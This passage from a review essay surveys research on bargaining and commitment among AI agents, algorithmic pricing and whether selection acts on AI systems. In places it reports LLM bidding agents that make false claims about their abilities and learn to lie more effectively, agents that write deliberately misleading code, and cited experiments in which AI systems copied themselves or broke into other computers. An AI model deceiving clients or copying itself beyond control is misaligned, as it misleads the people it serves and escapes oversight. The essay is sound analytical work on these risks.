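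Costly delay could change that. After discounting, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents kept 77% of the highest possible joint profit, while pairs of Gemini-3-Pro agents kept only about 68%. Suppose that mixed pairs keep 72% and divide it as in the table. In a population using GPT-5.2, the first Gemini users would earn 40% of the possible joint profit, compared with 38% for everyone else. Once everyone had switched, each would earn only 34%, but a user who went back to GPT-5.2 would earn even less, 32%, so the population would be locked in. This result depends on the assumed 72%, and would not occur if mixed pairs kept less than 69% or more than 77%.

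### Choosing how patient an agent acts

The discount factor in an agent's prompt can differ from how much its user actually loses from delay. Announced patience affected how the profit was split much more than model tier did. When agents bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 71% of the profit when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, but 40% when the two were swapped.

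Liang and Xu then asked which discount factor a user should put in the prompt when the other side's is 0.9. When the user's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if the prompt gave 0.9. When the true factor was 0.9, no model earned more on average as a seller if the prompt gave a lower one. As buyers, however, five of the nine did better when the prompt understated their users' patience.

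Announced patience works as a commitment here because the researchers tell both agents the discount factor and each agent bargains accordingly. In a real market, the other side would need a reason to believe it. Liang and Xu leave open what happens when both users choose their settings strategically. If both overstated their patience, negotiations would probably take longer. Negotiations took 3.09 rounds when the buyer's discount factor was 0.7 and the seller's was 0.9, and 3.39 rounds when both were 0.9. If the true factor is 0.7 for both users, the extra 0.3 rounds would reduce their joint profit by about a tenth.

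### Models that concede

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 216 people and with specialised statistical agents. Groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values between 10 cents and a dollar for the other colours. For example, a player who valued a blue chip at 20 cents could sell it for one green chip to a player who valued it at 90 cents, and both would gain. Each player could propose three trades.

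The statistical agents estimated the other players' values from which trades those players accepted or refused, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. The others often refused these proposals, but the statistical agents still achieved 74–80% of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% and the language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, achieved up to 62%. People tended to propose trades that looked fair, while the language models made more generous offers, which their partners usually accepted.

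Each agent played only against its own kind, so the experiment doesn't show which kind would earn most in a mixed market. A conceding language model would probably accept any offer from a statistical agent that left it with some gain, which would give users a reason to adopt the statistical agent. Its adoption wouldn't necessarily reduce the total gain, because a refusal in this game uses up one of nine turns instead of ending the negotiation. Both language models in the experiment date from 2024, and the newer ones in Liang and Xu's study seem more willing to hold out for a better deal.

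### Contracts between agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested binding agreements in a board game called CT-Bench. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also gets two green chips, so they may need each other's chips. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and one who doesn't gets nothing.

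Players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but they can also break these promises. Before the game starts, they may negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

- A code contract lists the squares that each player will pay for. A separate language model turns the agreed terms into a structured record, and the payments are automatic once both players approve it. A player who cannot make a promised payment scores zero.
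- A natural-language contract consists of the negotiation itself. The separate model rereads it at each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
- A points contract makes a player who reaches the goal give the other up to 20 points.

Six models played against their own copies on 80 boards.

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Games in which both reached the goal |
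| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77% | 60% |
| Code | 89% | 79% |
| Points | 78% | 62% |
| Natural language | 75% | 57% |

Code contracts helped most when players would otherwise have had to trust each other. In a version where players exchanged chips immediately, the contracts raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%.

On boards where neither player could finish alone, players with natural-language contracts did worse than players with no contract. Both players reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code contract. The judging model made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so poor enforcement does not explain the result. The terms were not much worse than those of code contracts, since both kinds supplied about 2.6 of the four chips that players needed from each other in total. Players had to arrange the rest during the game, but those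 with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals. When they declined to trade, they usually gave the existing contract as a reason.

On half the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and the other could not. Code contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. In just 6% of these games, both players did better than they could have done without interacting. Users who are usually in the stronger position would therefore have little reason to adopt such contracts, which require both players to agree.

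Points contracts let the stronger player claim part of the gain. On unequal boards, 39% of points contracts had only one player due to receive anything. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points. The earlier models of agreements with compensation did not include such ultimatums, which are committed demands made during negotiation.

### Programs that read each other

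Contracts need someone to enforce them. In an open-source game, each player instead submits a program that receives the other player's code and then chooses an action. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs for which neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give the example of Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Suppose two players submit it for a single prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Both programs cooperate, so each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else,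 CliqueBot defects, and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although defecting would be better if the other player's action were fixed.

A similar program could act as a secret handshake and break the lock-in of the commit-or-yield game. It yields to exact copies of itself and commits against everyone else. Impostors could exploit newcomers who yield to anyone with the right mark, but they can't exploit this program, because it yields only to programs with the same code, which also yield to it.

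However, the handshake fails if two groups use programs that differ by even a single character. Each group then treats the other as strangers, and both commit. When the groups are the same size, everyone earns 1.5 on average, less than the 1.67 at the game's resting point. Programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other will cooperate are less sensitive to how the code is written. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that can read only part of each other's code. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, giving programs more information increased cooperation under replicator dynamics.

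Public strategies can also be written in plain English instead of code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) had language models interpret such strategies and decide whether one player would share money with another. Strategies that shared only with suitable recipients did better than always sharing or always taking. Players in this game can still cooperate when a strategy is reworded, but a model may misread the strategy.

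### The programs that language models write

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand strategic code. The models had to predict whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time.

Agents using the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play ten-round games. They rewrote the programs over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff without deception or exploitation, others to deceive when it helped, and others simply to maximise their payoff.

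The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead a reader. Even so, they did not earn much more than their opponents. After the first stage, agents of all kinds relied less on reading the opponent's code during play.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the measured payoffs to calculate which kinds of agent would spread under replicator dynamics. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable. Agents generally earned most against cooperative opponents, so deceivers earned less from each other than from cooperators. They also earned less from cooperators than cooperators earned from each other, since otherwise they could have invaded the cooperative population. The deceptive population is therefore worse off than the cooperative one but still stable, which makes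 it a case of lock-in.

The result was different in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. When one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. The agents that simply maximised their payoff took over from every starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that effective reciprocal strategies are easy to write for the prisoner's dilemma but harder for a game that also requires planning movements. Agents that can see each other's code may therefore still fail to cooperate if they cannot write programs that reward cooperation and resist exploitation.

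### Bids that misstate an agent's abilities

In an open-source game, the code a player shows is the code that runs, but a bidder's description of its own abilities may be false. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language model agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its true abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once.

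The table gives the results of single bids when the instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 94%, 98% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8%, 44% | 88%, 94% |
| Grok-4 | 10%, 40% | 86%, 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 90%, 96% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 88%, 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 84%, 92% |

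Most bidders already made false claims before they rewrote anything. Afterwards, a larger share of their statements contained false claims, but the number of contracts they won rose much more sharply. They may have become better at lying, selling, or both.

A version that told agents to prefer honesty was not a test of honest bidding. Some of these agents won often, and Gemini won every contract, but Gemini and Kimi still made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting.

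Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment does not test this claim. The agents rewrote their instructions only once and, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, each agent changed itself instead of competing to be copied.

Each contest also ended when the client chose a bidder, so a winner lost nothing if it could not do the work. In theory, deception can fail to spread if deceivers lose more than they gain, but in this market they had almost nothing to lose. If users copied the instructions of winning bidders in such a market, effective false claims would probably spread. A bidder that won this way would take the contract from another bidder, and the client could end up with a less capable supplier.

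### Which commitments raise joint payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation using the same six models and four games. One was a contract that sets payments between players based on what each does. In a prisoner's dilemma where players get 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the cooperator otherwise, a contract could make a lone defector pay the cooperator 2. Cooperating would then earn 2 and defecting 1, whatever the other player did. Another was a mediator that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everyone knows.

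In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after replicator dynamics among the six models. Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate this for reputation, because partners changed every round.

| Arrangement | Average payoff in a mixed population | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | 23–32% | Not calculated |
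| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators raised joint payoffs because they let one player's cooperation depend on the other's or be rewarded by it. Code contracts did the same in CT-Bench, and open code can do so without an outside enforcer. Announcing patience and issuing ultimatums mainly changed who got the gains, and holding out for a larger share could reduce the total by causing delay. False claims in bidding moved contracts from one bidder to another.

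Contracts can also shift payoffs between models while raising them. In Tewolde and colleagues' mixed population, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o earned 45%. After selection, Gemini's payoff fell to about 100%, probably because the models it had profited from had become rare.

Selection therefore increased cooperation under these arrangements and reduced the little there was without them. But the calculation began with equal shares of six models, most of which could already use contracts and mediators. Rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, so a population that started there might never begin to sign contracts.

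## What is seen in deployed pricing systems and AI agents

In real markets, firms and users make the choices that researchers made in these experiments, such as which contracts agents can sign and what agents can see of each other. Researchers then have to work out afterwards what happened. The best field evidence so far concerns pricing software. A program that sets prices by a fixed rule can work as a commitment until someone changes the rule.

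Most pricing software seems to be of this simple kind. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2017 European Commission report, which found that most online firms tracked competitors' prices and that two thirds of those firms used pricing software. Rule-based tools remain far more common in e-commerce than reinforcement learning.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

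Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on the stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost. They did not know when each station adopted the software, so they looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station set its prices. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became available.

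Stations that expected higher margins might have been more eager to adopt the software, so comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore relied on whether a brand's headquarters had adopted it. A headquarters decides for many stations at once, so conditions at a single station should have little influence on its decision. The method would fail if the adopting brands also changed something else that affected margins.

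In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that adopting algorithmic pricing raised petrol stations' margins by 9%, but only in markets with more than one station. In markets with exactly two, margins did not change when only one station adopted it, but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would be a little over 2 cents.

The gain probably came from weaker competition, because software that only predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors too. How competition weakened is less clear. The two programs may each have learned that cutting prices is unprofitable, which would be learned collusion. Fast automatic responses to price cuts could also have removed the incentive to cut, without any learning. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also discuss the possibility that rivals coordinate through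 a shared software provider. The researchers knew of no direct evidence that any software firm or fuel brand had behaved anticompetitively.

### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Pricing technology can also raise prices when only one firm has the advantage. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) analysed about 3.6 million prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at five large US online retailers, from April 2018 to October 2019. Some retailers updated their prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

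In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown write that slower firms have little reason to compete on price with a rival that can respond quickly, so they may settle for high prices. The faster firm then charges less than they do, but more than it would if all the firms set prices at the same time.

As a numerical example, take the externality game with k = 0.5 and m = 1. A seller who charges x against a rival's price of y sells 1 + 0.5y − x units and has no costs. Suppose the fast seller always replies to the slow seller's price y with its own most profitable price, (1 + 0.5y)/2. When the slow seller raises its price by 1, the fast seller raises its own by 0.25, so the slow seller loses fewer customers than it would if the fast seller's price stayed fixed. In the last row of the table, the fast seller's program instead always matches the slow seller's price.

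| How the fast seller sets its price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the same time as its rival | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Afterwards, with its best reply | 0.679 | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| Afterwards, by matching | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the second row, the fast seller sets whatever price is best for it at each moment. Any commitment comes from the slow seller, which can't quickly change its price. In the third row, the fast seller is committed, because its program will not drop its price from 1 to 0.75 even though doing so would raise its profit to 0.563. Prices therefore reach the level that two colluding sellers would choose, without any agreement between the sellers or any learning by their programs.

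A fast seller and a slow one can both have no incentive to change speed, because if either matched the other, both would go back to earning 0.444. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that a firm can also profit from adopting slower technology in Brown and MacKay's model.

Both sellers gain from these arrangements and their customers pay more. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) distinguishes this harm from collusion and reports that large retailers such as Amazon and Walmart.com already use algorithms with the features that cause it. The evidence for the harm is partly indirect, because Brown and MacKay observed the differences in speed but had to use a model to infer that they raise prices. Nobody could observe the same retailers competing without the technology.

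In the table, one fast seller is enough to raise both prices, but in German markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted pricing software. The German result therefore fits learned collusion or a shared provider better than a one-sided commitment. But the comparison is loose, because a station without the software may still have been able to change prices quickly by hand.

### Programs that raise prices and people who undercut them

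Some pricing programs take the lead in raising prices. According to *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Musolff found in 2022 that repricing programs follow Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other in steps until one jumps back to a high price. This prompts the others to raise theirs.

The same paper has evidence that prices may be lower when algorithms both set prices and bid for advertising. One possible reason is that the algorithms learn to bid less against each other, which reduces sellers' costs. Learned coordination between algorithms may therefore not always harm customers.

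People can also disrupt collusion between pricing algorithms. In the laboratory experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The algorithms colluded when they played each other, but there was only limited evidence of collusion once people decided whether to use them. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The paper suggests that this result may understate the risk, because more firms would adopt an algorithm they believed to be collusive and profitable.

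A pricing rule is a weak commitment if its owner can override it whenever that looks profitable. Field researchers would need to know how often firms override their rules, which they cannot learn from price records alone. These studies provide evidence about the effects of pricing technology after firms adopt it, but not about why it spreads or whether firms copy the pricing rules of more profitable rivals.

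### How far AI agents meet the conditions

Commitments can spread as they do in the models only if agents differ, users copy successful agents, opponents can see a commitment, and the commitment is binding. Today's AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

Agents differ because companies offer different models and users give them different instructions, but many agents may still behave alike. A company that changed how its model bargains could change the behaviour of every agent that uses it. The simulations in which hundreds of users each choose their own settings do not include such shared changes.

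The evidence that people or agents copy success is weak. De Marzo and colleagues found that agents copied whatever was visible and recent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the forces that select AI systems. It also includes a forecast, not based on measurement, that replacing agents according to their performance after release could become more important.

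Rivals can often infer a pricing rule from public prices, but an AI assistant's instructions usually stay private. Hammond and colleagues report that having agents read each other's code has not yet found practical applications, and that agents with the power to make commitments are not yet widespread. Being able to spend a user's money lets an agent complete a purchase, but does not let it prove that it will refuse every worse offer.

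There is some evidence that deployed AI systems have caused collective harm. Willis and colleagues cite AI crawlers, programs that collect training data, which took some small code-hosting websites offline by downloading too aggressively. This resembles overuse of a shared resource and did not depend on commitment.

There is no field evidence on commitments between AI agents. Apparently nobody has yet followed deployed agents that bargain for different users and measured whether agents with tougher settings earn more, whether users then copy those settings, or how often two tough agents fail to agree.

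### The dispute over AI evolution

Researchers also disagree about whether natural selection acts on AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it could become a dominant force in AI development. Selection requires only that variants differ, that some spread more than others, and that copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet these conditions, and he expects competition to favour selfish systems because altruism evolves only in limited circumstances.

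In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich object that these conditions are minimal and that AI development differs in important ways from evolution in the wild. Developers decide which systems to copy, release or withdraw, and they can partly foresee the results. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders may select for obedience. Competition also doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Aviation became safer because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced standards, and airlines suffered when they neglected it.

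In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where that control erodes. They are more worried that a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem one. The reason, according to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is that unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits that did not help animals escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help AI escape.

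Boudry replied that this overstates how close AI is to such a state. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Reply to Boudry*, 2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test complex systems only by observing their behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that evolution did not produce this ability, but argued that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

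Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also worked for millennia without understanding what happened inside their animals. Boudry adds that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception works. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree about the most dangerous case.

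Much of this dispute is about whether AI systems will come to act for themselves, but commitments can spread even if they don't. A user who keeps a hard-bargaining agent because it gets better deals is like a breeder, with full control over the agent's reproduction. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could select its systems for lethality.

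Boudry's point about deception is convincing for a model with fixed parameters, but less so for the instructions users give it, since users may copy the instructions given to a bidder that wins by making false claims. The comparison with aviation is also limited. Passengers avoid unsafe airlines because they themselves would be at risk, but when a tough agent wins a concession or causes an impasse, at least part of the loss falls on someone who did not choose that agent.

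Unlike blind selection, a developer can foresee the collective loss and refuse to release agents that cause it. A developer with clients on both sides of the impasse has the strongest reason to do so.

### Why the power to commit can help or harm

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". It can reduce conflict by solving problems of trust. For example, an AI system might bind itself to erase private information after using it, which a person cannot reliably do. They also mention the hypothesis that Germany's fear of Russia's growing power contributed to the First World War, and suggest that a credible Russian promise not to expand its influence might have helped prevent the war.

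An agent that can make credible promises can probably make credible threats too. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore them. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. This made retaliation more credible but also harder to stop after a mistake. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments are believable only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions to AI.

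These examples show how commitments can work, but they do not tell us which effect will be more common among AI agents.

### Changing the conditions

Testing agents in populations before release could stop harmful strategies from entering the market. Willis and colleagues propose mixing a model's Collective and Selfish programs in every proportion, in groups of 4 to 256, and measuring the total payoff of each mixture. At a minimum, the Collective programs should do well when they are the majority. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing against a wide range of other agents, including hostile ones.

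For bargaining agents, such a test should also measure how readily a model gives way, because yielding makes commitment profitable for its opponents. It should score agents by what they earn, not by whether they beat their opponents. An extorter in the repeated prisoner's dilemma never does worse than its partner, so a contest that counted wins would favour it even when it earned little. Passing the test would not guarantee good behaviour after release, because users can then change the instructions and rivals can adapt.

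Limiting agents' ability to bind themselves unilaterally would target commitments directly, but weak limits might achieve nothing. In the commit-or-yield game, suppose a platform blocks some attempts to commit before the other side sees them, and the blocked agents yield instead. Trying to commit gives a higher payoff than yielding as long as fewer than two thirds of agents are actually committed, so more agents try, and the average payoff doesn't improve until the platform blocks over a third of attempts. Blocking half raises it from 1.67 to 2.25, and blocking 90% raises it to 2.97.

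Keeping a human in the loop can make outcomes worse if the human steps in only after an impasse. Suppose people arrange an even split in a fifth of the meetings between two committed agents, and yielders still give way as before. Committing is now less risky, so the committed share rises from 67% to 83%, and the average payoff falls from 1.67 to 1.33. These interventions make the population better off only if they succeed in more than five ninths of impasses. It would be safer to let humans cancel a commitment before it wins a concession.

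A regulator could limit how quickly pricing software responds to rivals. In the externality game, the price returns to 0.667 when both sellers have to set their prices at the same time. A speed limit might not stop learned collusion, which does not depend on one seller being faster.

Agents can make better use of the power to bind themselves by entering enforceable mutual agreements, which raised joint payoffs in the contract experiments. Real agents would need someone to enforce the terms and rules about who is liable when an agent breaks them. They would also need limits on what they can agree to, since a contract between sellers to keep prices high benefits them at their customers' expense.

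Hammond and colleagues suggest giving each agent a unique identifier so that it can build a reputation. This could help cooperative agents find each other, but it could also help a stubborn agent become known for never backing down, which is what makes commitment advantageous in the models. Hammond and colleagues think a reputation for stubbornness would often be less viable, because an agent has to carry out threats that also harm itself to earn one. A record of whether an agent keeps its agreements would probably be safer than a general description of how it bargains.

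Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose records that track settings as well as agents. Developers of high-impact systems would record how prompts, memories and tools pass from one version to the next, and release only signed variants that they could later revoke. Regulators would check whether a system can create new copies, pass on changes, vary, face selection and act on its environment. If researchers could link these records to earnings, they could finally test whether users copy the settings that earn most.

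A developer could also break some kinds of lock-in by replacing a harmful setting everywhere at once. One reset could be enough in the ten-slice cake game, but in the commit-or-yield game the developer would have to keep revoking new commitments.
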